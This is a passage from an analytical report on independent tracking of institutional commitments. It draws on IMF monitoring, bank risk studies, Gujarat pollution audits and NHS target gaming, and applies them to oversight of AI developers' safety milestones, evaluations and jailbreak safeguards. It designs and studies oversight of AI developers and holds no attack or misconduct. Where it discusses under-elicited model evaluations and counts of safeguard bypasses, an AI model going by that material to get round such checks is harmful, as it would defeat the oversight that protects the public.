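For the 2020 meeting, the IMF sorted the 24 stalled actions by the reason they had stalled. It proposed to rewrite eight, two because staff weren't complying with guidelines and six because nobody could say what would count as success. It proposed to drop the other 16 from the monitoring reports, six because they called for long-term technical or cultural change and ten because it judged that other work had overtaken them. The auditors had designed the categories, but the Strategy, Policy and Review Department applied them, in consultation with the auditors and the departments responsible. The Strategy, Policy and Review Department had actions of its own in the plans, so it had a stake in which actions would no longer be reported to the Board. The Board made the final decision.

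Some of these proposals were sensible. One action was to build a forecasting model covering many countries, which the IMF now considered too complex and costly to be worth it. Dropping another action was more troubling. After examining the IMF's performance before the 2008 financial crisis, the evaluation office had recommended that management encourage staff to challenge management's views. One of management's actions in response was to have staff report on the "traction" of past advice, meaning roughly how much it influenced the countries concerned. That promise was much less uncomfortable for management. The auditors then struggled to judge the action because it had no measure of success, and the IMF dropped it, saying that a coming policy review would deal with traction.

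The share of country reports that discussed traction rose from about 30% to 80%, but that doesn't show whether an economist at the IMF can safely contradict her managers. The recommendation lost most of its meaning when management turned it into an action, before tracking began. A tracking team that checks progress only against the owner's plan will miss this kind of loss, so it should also compare the plan with the original commitment.

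The directors accepted the proposals with some reservations and insisted on keeping an action to raise the share of women and of people from underrepresented regions among senior staff. They agreed to follow it for five more reports, the last of which was the IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025). The IMF then retired the action although it was still overdue. The IMF had met two of its diversity benchmarks for 2021–25 and got between 86% and 94% of the way to the others, and a working group recommended extending the deadline to 2030. A number of directors said they were concerned. The IMF will follow progress through other channels, but the action no longer appears in the one report that lists missed deadlines.

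According to the 2025 report, the IMF closed 24 of 48 actions, or 50%, compared with an average of 35% over the previous seven reports. Of the 24 that remained open, 16 were overdue, including 11 that had missed their dates within the past year. Six of the 16 were waiting for the same guidance note, so a single delay accounted for more than a third of the overdue actions. Counts like these depend on how finely a plan divides the work.

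They also depend on definitions. In 2020 the auditors still treated an action as open if staff had carried it out "in form" but the results hadn't appeared, which kept the handover guidelines open. By 2025 the definitions no longer included that rule, and "closed" explicitly covered unimplemented actions with "proper justification". The looser definition could explain some of the rise in the closure rate, though the change may be smaller than it looks because the Board could already dispose of an action in other ways. The difference between closing an action and implementing it is also easily lost. In April 2026 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2026) reported to member countries that staff had "completed" the 24 actions. The IMF's own list of implemented actions has 23, so the other one may be the retired diversity action.

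The labels for late work also became gentler. In 2020 the auditors had a category for stalled actions, but in 2025 the only label for a late action was "overdue but progressing". One action with that label was a promise the IMF had partly abandoned, to publish indices of how open countries are to capital flows. The simpler indices, due by the end of 2021, were ready but waiting for a paper to explain them. The IMF had decided not to publish the more detailed set, due by the end of 2023.

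Closing an action also takes a lot of judgement. The rewritten action on handovers required satisfaction "considerably higher than a majority" in staff surveys for two years running. The auditors accepted it as done in 2025 without giving the satisfaction percentages, though they noted that practices still varied and that ordinary economists were less satisfied than the heads of their teams. They also suggested closing an action on the confidential information that governments share with the IMF, although part of it, an assessment in a later policy review, never happened because the IMF cancelled the review. The supporting surveys were favourable, but their response rate had fallen from 83% in 2021 to 48% in 2023. In both cases the auditors recorded the weaknesses alongside their verdict, so outsiders can question it.

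The auditors leave it to the evaluation office to assess whether an action had the effect the Board wanted. The office can also send the directors its own comments on the monitoring report. This division of work proved useful in 2025, when the IMF closed an action on how quickly the heads of country teams change jobs. Staff had proposed to measure whether at least 80% of the heads stay for two years or more, alongside the existing target of a three-year average. The action only required an analysis and a proposal, so it was reasonable for the auditors to close it. But the evaluation office doubted that the new measure would do enough to keep experienced people in place, and the directors broadly agreed.

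The IMF recently added a procedure for assessing whether a delay is dangerous, which directors had requested for years. According to the IMF's *Eleventh Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans*, many directors suggested that the Office of Risk Management do the assessment. Under the version the Board approved in November 2025, the late department assesses the risk, the risk office can comment, and the auditors include the assessment in their report. A "slippage" includes any material change in an action's scope and any delay that staff foresee before the deadline. These are good definitions and would have covered both changes that Anthropic made to its roadmap goals in 2026. Having the late department write the first draft of the assessment is less reassuring. In the trial run, one action slipped, and staff concluded that the remaining risk was manageable.

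### Comparing the trackers

The table compares the three trackers whose lists of promises covered a whole government, agency or institution. BP's expert had a narrower job, and his case is mainly relevant to the question of scope.

| | Delivery Unit | Return to Flight Task Group | IMF internal auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the tracker | The prime minister | NASA's Administrator | The IMF, after an outside evaluation criticised the old system |
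| Access | Departments' delivery plans and data | Details of NASA's tests, redesigns and procedures | Internal documents and meetings with the responsible departments |
| Standard of evidence | Results compared with a forecast path | Whether NASA had met the intent of each recommendation | Whether staff had "substantially addressed" the action, which involves judgement |
| What happened on disagreement | The problem could go to the prime minister | The group published its verdict and the Administrator decided whether to fly | The action stayed open, and the Board could keep, rewrite or retire it |
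| What fell outside the scope | Targets outside the 17 priorities | The safety of the next flight, and the 14 recommendations that could wait | Whether the actions worked |

None of these trackers could stop a decision or force anyone to finish work. Their influence depended on whether a powerful person had to deal with what they found. Blair gave the Delivery Unit his own time, and Griffin had to decide about a launch within days of receiving the Task Group's verdict. But the IMF's Board approved the auditors' 2018 report without discussion, and no decision depended on it. If a safety commitment at an AI developer is due just before a model's release, the directors have a reason to read about it that week, but they can easily put the report aside when no release is near.

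The trackers also differed in how long they stayed. The Task Group warned NASA not to let its retrained mission managers lose their skills again, as had happened before Columbia, but a temporary panel can't come back in five years to check. The IMF had the same problem in the 1990s, when it relied on outside evaluators who left once the Board had discussed their reports, and this was one reason it created a permanent office. Permanence also has drawbacks. Kaberuka and his colleagues repeated a warning from 2006 that the IMF's evaluation process could become "routinized and bureaucratized". An auditor who needs the same departments to cooperate every year may also find it easier to write "overdue but progressing" than to tell them that the work has stopped.

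## Statistical studies and experiments on independent checking

Case records can't show what would have happened without the tracker. To estimate this, researchers have compared many organisations with strong and weak internal checkers. Banks suit this kind of study because listed American banks publish details about their risk managers and the financial crisis of 2007–08 tested them all at about the same time. In India, a group of economists ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned changes to auditors' incentives.

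### Strong risk offices and losses in the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed bank holding companies that together held 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength of each company's risk office for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six items in the score concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether she was an executive officer, whether she was among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average. The score does not cover whom the chief risk officer reported to.

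The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the whole period. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. A reduction of that size would lower a 4.7% loss to about 4.2%. These banks also had fewer bad loans and better returns.

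One objection is selection bias. A bank whose leaders dislike risk may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Such a bank would do well in a crisis even if nobody listened to the officer.

Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 10% in a crisis and 50 aggressive banks each lose 30%. Risk offices have no effect on these losses, but 40 of the cautious banks have a strong risk office and only 10 of the aggressive banks do. The average loss is then 14% among banks with strong risk offices and 26% among the others. A researcher who couldn't see which banks were cautious might conclude that strong risk offices reduced losses by 12 percentage points.

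Selection can also work the other way. A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer for that reason, and a simple comparison would then make the officer look less useful than she was. To look for signs of which kind of selection was at work, Ellul and Yerramilli examined how banks reacted to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the worst share losses that year had weaker risk offices over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did. That looks more like lasting differences in how cautious banks are than like banks learning what protection they needed.

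Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks. In their data from 1995 to 2010, a bank's tail risk was about 13% lower in the year after its score rose by one standard deviation. This still doesn't rule out the possibility that a scare led banks to cut their risks and promote their risk officers in the same year.

Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's score from how much *other* banks of similar size had strengthened their risk offices between 1998 and 2000. A drop in one bank's appetite for risk shouldn't affect what its peers did, and the link between the score and lower tail risk held. But the method fails if the peers' changes are connected to the bank's later risks in some other way, which is quite possible because banks of similar size often deal with the same regulators and enter the same businesses. Ellul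 and Yerramilli claim only that changes in appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, which seems fair.

It is also unclear what the risk officers prevented. Banks with high scores seemed to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that link was no longer statistically significant once the calculation adjusted more flexibly for bank size. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the score into parts, lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with the financial experience and frequent meetings of the board's risk committee, rather than with the risk officer's relative pay. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part had a significant link of its own to tail risk.

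By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so merely having one did not distinguish the banks that suffered badly in the crisis from the others.

### Reporting to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, directly examined the risk officer's reporting line. They collected data on 372 American banks but had the reporting line for only 85, most of them large. They compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences in size, capital, lending and other characteristics.

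The 85 banks lost 26% on average. Other things equal, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than banks with neither reporting line, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Aebi and colleagues conclude that the risk officer and the chief executive should be at the same level, and ideally both report to the board.

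These figures come from 13 banks. Seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The calculation used 16 explanatory variables. With so few cases, one or two banks that happened to own few bad mortgages could change the answer considerably. Selection is also a serious problem, because a board that asks to hear from the risk officer directly was probably already worried about risk. Aebi and colleagues looked at reporting lines from before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused them, but they acknowledge having no valid way to correct for characteristics they couldn't observe.

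Their other results give reason not to judge a bank by its organisation chart. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives had no significant link with returns. Having a dedicated risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these numbers, a committee would need to meet six or seven times a year to make up the difference, and the typical committee met four times. Only about 20 of the 85 banks had such a committee, so these results are too weak to support a rule of seven meetings a year, but it is still reasonable to think that a committee that seldom meets does little good.

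Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some calculations they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed the banks to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. If so, reporting risks directly to the board is useful only when the directors want to hear about them.

Risk officers belong to management, so the bank studies don't directly test internal auditors. Ege (2013) studied them directly in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, using survey data from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) on 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. He scored each company's internal audit team on its experience, certification, training and size, its relationship with the audit committee (the directors who oversee auditing), and whether the company used the team to train future managers. He then searched enforcement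 cases and settled shareholder lawsuits for credible allegations that top executives had committed fraud, bribery or similar offences.

The chance of misconduct in a given year was 9.9% on average. For a company whose audit team scored one standard deviation above the mean, it was about 2.3 percentage points lower, or roughly 7.6%, after Ege controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

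Ege then examined the auditors' competence and objectivity separately and found that only competence was associated with less misconduct. This is a problem for the view that independence matters most, but part of the explanation may be that a survey measures experience and certificates better than it measures freedom from pressure. A company can truthfully answer that its auditors report to the audit committee even when the finance director decides what they work on. It is also possible that independence helps only when auditors know enough to find something, and *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* stresses that the two are important jointly. But Ege's result doesn't support the idea that a company can make up for weak auditors by giving them a better reporting line.

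Ege's data include only misconduct that came to light. Skilled auditors might expose more of it, which would make them look worse than they are, or they might help a company settle problems quietly before regulators notice, which would make them look better than they are. Ege also found that companies hired more experienced and better-certified auditors after a scandal, but their auditors' objectivity changed no more than at similar companies. He sees the hiring as a sign that companies think internal audit helps monitor executives. Executives may also find it easier to accept more skilled auditors than more independent ones.

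More recent work has the same limits. *The Real Effects of Internal Audit Function Quality* (Abbott, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, 2022) found that companies with better internal audit teams invested more efficiently, with less overspending and underspending, although the result didn't hold in every subsample. The link was stronger in more complex companies, where directors presumably find it harder to see what's going on. But well-run companies probably both hire good auditors and invest sensibly, so better auditing may not have caused the better investment.

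In an experiment, the researcher chooses the reporting line, so careful companies can't choose the better arrangement themselves. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) had internal auditors judge the risk of fraud under different reporting lines. The auditors saw more personal danger in reporting a high risk to the audit committee than to management, so reporting to the committee did not simply make them franker.

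This makes sense from the auditor's point of view. She can discuss a worrying finding with a manager and withdraw it if she turns out to be wrong. If she reports it to the board, directors may start an investigation, and the managers she works with will know she caused it. So if she is unsure, she has a reason to soften the finding or wait for more evidence. Nobody's job is at risk in an experiment, so we can't judge from the result how strong this effect is in a real company. But the result does suggest that a reporting line to the board needs protection for the person who uses it.

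### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from factory audits. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to change how auditors checked a random half of 473 industrial plants, most of them in textiles.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the regulator. Under the ordinary system, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

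The system had formal safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

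Duflo and colleagues changed four things at the treated plants, starting with the audits for 2009. One change was to assign each plant an auditor at random. The plant had to accept that auditor, so auditors could no longer win or keep clients by being lenient.

They also paid the auditors from a central fund. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered a proper audit with a small profit and didn't depend on what the auditor found.

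Engineering colleges then re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. Auditors knew re-checks might happen, but in the first year nobody told them the consequences of a bad result.

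In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the re-check readings, to put different pollutants on one scale. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the re-checks exactly would score zero, and one whose water readings were 0.4 standard deviations too low and whose air readings were 0.2 too low would score −0.3. Because the differences keep their signs, honest errors in both directions tend to cancel out, but readings that are consistently too low do not. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

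The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors, to find out how honest the usual reports were. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit and 7% above it, while the colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors who wanted each plant to pass without looking suspiciously clean would be expected to produce this pattern.

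Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 56% of readings within the limits at ordinary plants, while the auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. At the treated plants, the gap was about 5 points. The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 23 points, or roughly 80%. Comparing these gaps is better than comparing the auditors' reports alone, because the treated plants might have become cleaner. Some false reporting remained, and the treated auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

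The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid them and when someone might re-check their work. Of the 34 firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both systems that year. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm, they still found higher reported pollution at the treated plants, so the result can't be explained just by the new system attracting more honest firms.

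Higher fees alone don't seem to explain the change. Doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the samples, while the average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, so a typical auditor had little to gain financially from the extra work.

In a survey about six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. It had used such penalties in the year before the experiment, when it cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the sample.

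The main weakness is that the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much random assignment, the fee or the re-checks would have achieved alone. The 80% reduction comes from the last season of the second year, when accuracy pay was also in force. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that accuracy pay helped, but it isn't experimental. About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, though adjusting for which kinds of plant submitted audits hardly changed the results.

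The experiment also lasted only two years. In a permanent system, plants might find ways to bribe the auditors the state assigned them. But auditors who expected many more years of this work would have more to lose if caught lying.

### Which features have the best evidence

The table puts the features in order, from the best evidence to the weakest.

| Feature | Where the evidence comes from | What it supports |
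|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the audited party assigns and pays the checker, and outsiders re-check a random sample | A randomised experiment at 473 plants (Duflo and colleagues) | As a package, these changes caused more truthful reports and lower pollution |
| Pay for accuracy | The second year of the same experiment | It probably added to the effect, but no random comparison isolates it |
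| A senior risk officer and an active, experienced board committee | 72 banks (Ellul and Yerramilli) | A correlation with smaller losses, with serious attempts to deal with selection |
| Experienced and well-trained auditors | 617 companies (Ege) | A correlation with less misconduct |
| Reporting to the board | 13 banks with a known line to the board or chief executive (Aebi and colleagues), and the experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose | A correlation that a few banks could overturn, and a sign that auditors may hold back |
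| Having a risk officer or risk committee at all | The studies of banks | Little or no sign of a benefit from the title or the committee alone |

The top row combines three features because Duflo and colleagues think each depends on the others. If the plant still chooses its auditor, re-checks are a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If someone else chooses the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work, she can't afford to take the samples. And if the fee is generous but nobody re-checks her, she can keep the money and take a bribe as well. The reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment didn't test versions with only some of the features, so a company that copied only the re-checks couldn't count on a similar improvement.

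The reporting line may still matter despite its low ranking. No study here randomly assigned reporting lines in working companies, and 13 banks are too few to settle the question. The experiment in Gujarat offers some indirect support for reporting to the board. Inside a company, the person an auditor reports to often decides her assignments and pay. Moving those decisions from an executive to the board would change the same things that the researchers changed in Gujarat, but a new reporting line that leaves them with the executive would not.

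### From factories and banks to AI developers

An AI developer would resemble the old system in Gujarat if a research department picked who reviews its milestones and influenced that person's pay. To copy the new system, the developer could have the head of the tracking team assign the reviewers, give the department no say in their pay, and ask someone outside the team to re-check some of the tracking team's decisions. The same concern about payment applies to outside assessors who work inside a developer and are paid by it.

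How well repeat checks would work depends partly on the commitment. A college could repeat an auditor's pollution reading within days and compare the two numbers. A second reviewer could check the date of a model evaluation, or the list of staff who can access a model's weights, in much the same way. It would be harder to repeat a judgement that a safeguard would stop a determined attacker, and if the two reviewers disagreed, neither would necessarily be wrong.

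An AI developer also has far fewer items to check. In Gujarat, hundreds of readings made the suspicious cluster below the limit easy to see. If a developer closes 30 milestones in a year, a 20% sample contains six. Six re-checks may deter carelessness, but they are too few to measure how often the team gets things wrong.

Safety researchers at an AI developer also differ from the Gujarat auditors. Many of the auditors seem to have invented readings, and the risk of being caught is a good deterrent to that. The researchers are more likely to believe their own optimistic reports. Duflo and colleagues mention a view from psychology that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. Their experiment shows that better incentives can overcome a close commercial relationship, but it can't show how much of the remaining bias was unconscious. An AI developer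 may therefore benefit less from re-checks than Gujarat did, especially if its reports were already fairly honest.

Truthful reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could punish the plants. A developer that improves its tracking without deciding what happens after a bad report will probably get a result closer to the IMF's, with stricter reports but much of the work still late.

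The studies of banks apply less well to AI developers, because they measure success mainly by what happened to the bank and its shareholders. A bank that ignores its risk officer may lose its own money, so its directors have a reason to listen, at least after the first large loss. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people outside the company, so the directors and the chief executive might both prefer to release it. A tracking team that reported to the board would then be taking its concerns to people with much the same incentives as the executives.

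Selection will also make it hard to learn from the first AI developers that set up tracking teams. These will probably be developers whose leaders already took their commitments seriously, so they would probably keep more promises even if the teams did nothing. There are too few leading developers for the statistical correction that Ellul and Yerramilli attempted with 72 banks. A developer could learn more from a small experiment. It would tell the owners of a random half of its milestones to expect a re-check, then re-check both halves and compare how many of the milestones reported as complete really are.

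## Why progress on safety is hard to measure

A re-check can confirm that a developer completed a milestone, but not that completing it made anyone safer. The developer may have finished the less important work, tailored its work to the measure, been lucky so far, or changed the measure along the way.

### Eighteen milestones out of twenty

Suppose a developer meets 18 of its 20 safety milestones for the year, or 90%. The 18 are mostly reports, policies and training courses, and each provides 2% of the risk reduction planned from all 20. The two unmet milestones are an alarm that detects the theft of model weights and a safeguard against helping people make biological weapons, and each would provide 32%. The developer has therefore achieved only 36% of the planned reduction.

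The numbers are invented, but the unfinished milestones in a real programme are unlikely to be a random pair. Staff usually do the easy work first, as they probably did at the IMF, and the hard work would often reduce risk the most.

Each milestone could be weighted by its importance, but nobody can really measure whether a theft alarm should count for 32% of the score. If the owners choose the weights after seeing the results, the weighted score is no better than the simple one. It would be safer to have experts from outside the project rank the milestones before the work starts, and to name the unfinished ones in reports, because a director learns more from reading that the theft alarm is four months late than from reading "90%".

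Measuring outcomes instead of outputs helps only if the outcomes are the right ones. The Baker panel found that BP judged process safety by injury rates, and before the 2005 explosion the rate at its Texas City refinery was a third of the industry average. Hopkins (2009) notes in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that nobody in the airline industry would judge flight safety by how often staff get hurt.

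BP had a better measure available. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of times material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose 52%, from 399 a year to 607. But BP didn't reward anyone for reducing that number. Cost-cutting determined half of most workers' bonuses and safety only 10%, and BP measured safety by injuries. In 2004 the injury rate improved so much that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce. Three people died at the site that year, two of them in process accidents, but the official injury rate left out deaths.

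An AI developer could make a similar mistake by tracking how often its models give offensive answers. That number may matter for other reasons, but it is weak evidence of whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

Hopkins distinguishes three things a company can count, drawing on *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. The table gives a refinery example of each and a rough equivalent for a safeguard on an AI model.

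| What the company counts | At a refinery | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety activity | Share of alarm tests that staff carry out on time | Share of safeguard tests that staff carry out on time |
| Failures during tests | Share of alarms that fail the test | Share of test attacks that get past the safeguard |
| Failures in use | Alarms that fail while the plant is running | Real users who get past the safeguard |

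A refinery can test every alarm on time and find that half of them don't work. Most milestones record only activity, so a tracking team that counts completed milestones would give this refinery a perfect score. Hopkins thinks failures in use are the best guide to safety when there are enough of them to calculate a rate, because each one brings the plant closer to an accident.

Activity is also the easiest of the three to inflate. A manager who has to close more corrective actions can close them carelessly, and one who has to train more people can shorten the course. Managers can do this "in good conscience", as Hopkins points out, whereas understating how often equipment fails takes some dishonesty.

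Counting failures still requires careful definitions. The Baker panel wanted BP to count fires, and its definition of a fire had nine parts. It included soot inside a distillation tower and a short circuit in a switch, but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin. An AI developer should decide before it sees the numbers whether to count a user as having got past a safeguard when the model reveals one dangerous fact, or only when it gives usable instructions.

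### Hospital and ambulance targets in England

Tony Blair's government relied heavily on targets for public services, and his Delivery Unit monitored a few of the health targets. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined how hospitals and ambulance services in England responded to the targets. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each organisation, which combined about 50 kinds of target and emphasised a small number of key ones. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs.

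The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some reached only 40% in 1999–2000, but after this became a key target for the ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%.

The best evidence that the targets worked is a comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom, which didn't use star ratings. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had been waiting more than a year for hospital admission, according to official figures. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

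But some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as the times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes. This strongly suggests that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes as taking eight. The services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%.

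Some hospitals also kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some staff met another target, to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

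In the worst example, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the hospital's incident records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Nicholas Timmins is more positive. LSE, the London university where Bevan was a professor, quotes him as saying there is "no doubt" that the approach worked in England and that waiting times fell sharply. Patient surveys give some support to both views. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients said so, up from 69% two years earlier. So patients also noticed an improvement, but the 19-point gap between their figure and the hospitals' is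 too large to ignore, even allowing for faulty memories.

A manager who reports meeting a target may be telling the truth, but may also have neglected something that nobody measures, met the target's wording while defeating its purpose, or altered the data. The reported figure looks the same in every case, so a tracking team needs evidence from another source.

Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data, which nobody did systematically in England. When auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations in 2002, they found errors in at least one measure at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood also suggest not telling managers exactly what inspectors will check or when, and publishing the details afterwards. A tracking team at an AI developer could do this by waiting until the end of each quarter to choose, at random, which milestones to examine closely.

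They also want inspectors to visit in person, citing research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors nearly always get a useful tip from staff during a visit. An engineer at an AI developer might similarly mention over lunch that a safeguard listed as complete covers only one of the company's products.

Targets can also discourage people from doing more than they must. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. Anthropic promises to set new roadmap goals when it achieves the old ones, which could give its teams a similar reason to hold back. Its goal on finding jailbreaks shows no sign of this, since Anthropic closed it well before the deadline.

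### Anthropic's evaluation interval

A deadline can distort work even when nobody is trying to cheat. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

In its review of the first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A model tested without these can look less capable than it is. A tracking team that checked only the dates would have recorded these evaluations as complete and objected only to one round that finished three days late.

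The explanation is plausible, but a six-month interval is also easier to meet, so a company might prefer it whether or not its tests improved. The same caution applies when people argue that firm commitments in general distort safety work. A tracking team could test the explanation by comparing the quality of the evaluations before and after the change.

The longer interval also has a drawback, because a model can improve a good deal in six months. Anthropic's new rule partly dealt with this by also requiring an evaluation after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer could also run quick tests every three months and thorough ones every six. The tracking team would then check the dates of the quick tests and the quality of the thorough ones.

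### Twenty-four releases without a serious incident

Severe accidents are rare, so a developer can go for years without one even if its safeguards are poor. For example, a record of 24 model releases without a serious incident is only weak evidence that the risk from each release is low.

Let *p* be the chance that a release causes a serious incident. The chance that one release passes safely is then 1 − *p*. If the releases are independent and equally risky, the chance that *n* of them all pass safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the highest value that remains:

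*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 24 releases, the upper limit is 11.7%. So the chance of a serious incident could still be about 12% per release.

A convenient approximation is 3/*n*, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It gives 12.5% here and becomes more accurate as *n* grows. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Keyhole surgery was growing rapidly at the time, and some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died or even had complications.

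The 12% is an upper limit. The true chance of an incident may be far lower, but 24 releases are too few to tell. A developer would get through 24 releases without an incident 79% of the time if the chance were 1% per release, and 29% of the time if it were 5%. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the developer would need 299 releases without an incident, which would take about 90 years at one major release every 110 days.

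Even this calculation is too generous for AI. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* from a statistics textbook notes that it requires independent events with a constant probability. Successive models often share safeguards, so a flaw in one may be present in the next. Their abilities also change. Suppose the first 20 models were too weak to cause a severe accident whatever the safeguards. Then only the last four releases count, and with *n* = 4 the upper limit is about 53%.

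Better safeguards could also make a new model less risky than the old ones. The past record can't show which effect is larger. Even a record with no known misuse may be incomplete, because people may misuse a model months after its release or without the developer noticing.

Some statisticians object to relying on the upper limit at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends combining the record with everything else known and reporting the full range of uncertainty, because a deliberately cautious figure can lead to bad decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, suppose that none of the 24 releases led to a cyberattack, a biological attack or sabotage by the model. The upper limit for each is 11.7%, and combining the three as if they were separate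 risks gives 31%. But the developer has had 24 releases without *any* of these incidents, so the limit for all three together is still 11.7%.

These are good reasons not to treat the upper limit as an estimate. But an estimate that used everything else known would rely partly on expert opinion, and experts disagree a great deal about the risks of AI. With only 24 releases, the estimate would depend heavily on which experts the developer asked. A tracking team should at least make sure that the developer states the opinions it started from and didn't choose them after seeing the result.

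### Counting the events that come before an accident

When accidents are too rare to count, Hopkins recommends counting the events that lead up to them, going back only as far as necessary to find events common enough to give a rate. Texas City had several hundred leaks a year, enough to calculate a rate. Leaks matter because the only difference between a leak and a catastrophe is often whether the leak ignites, according to a statement quoted in ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators*.

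An AI developer could count how often users bypassed a safeguard on a dangerous subject, someone gained unauthorized access to model weights, or the system that monitors its models stopped working. Developers could also pool their records. Hopkins observes that a death rate can be meaningful for a whole industry even though a single site may go years without a death.

The events have to be ones that could lead to the accident. Many people in industry believed that minor injuries were a sign of major accidents to come. Hopkins, citing the safety researcher Hale, attributes this belief to a misreading of a well-known diagram. The leaks at Texas City were different because a leak could lead to an explosion.

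A rising count can also be a sign of better detection. If a developer installs a better monitor and finds 60 successful jailbreaks in a month instead of 20, its safeguards may be no worse than before. The tracking team should therefore report changes in detection alongside the count, and shouldn't let anyone's bonus depend on the count alone, because the easiest way to lower it would be to stop looking for jailbreaks.

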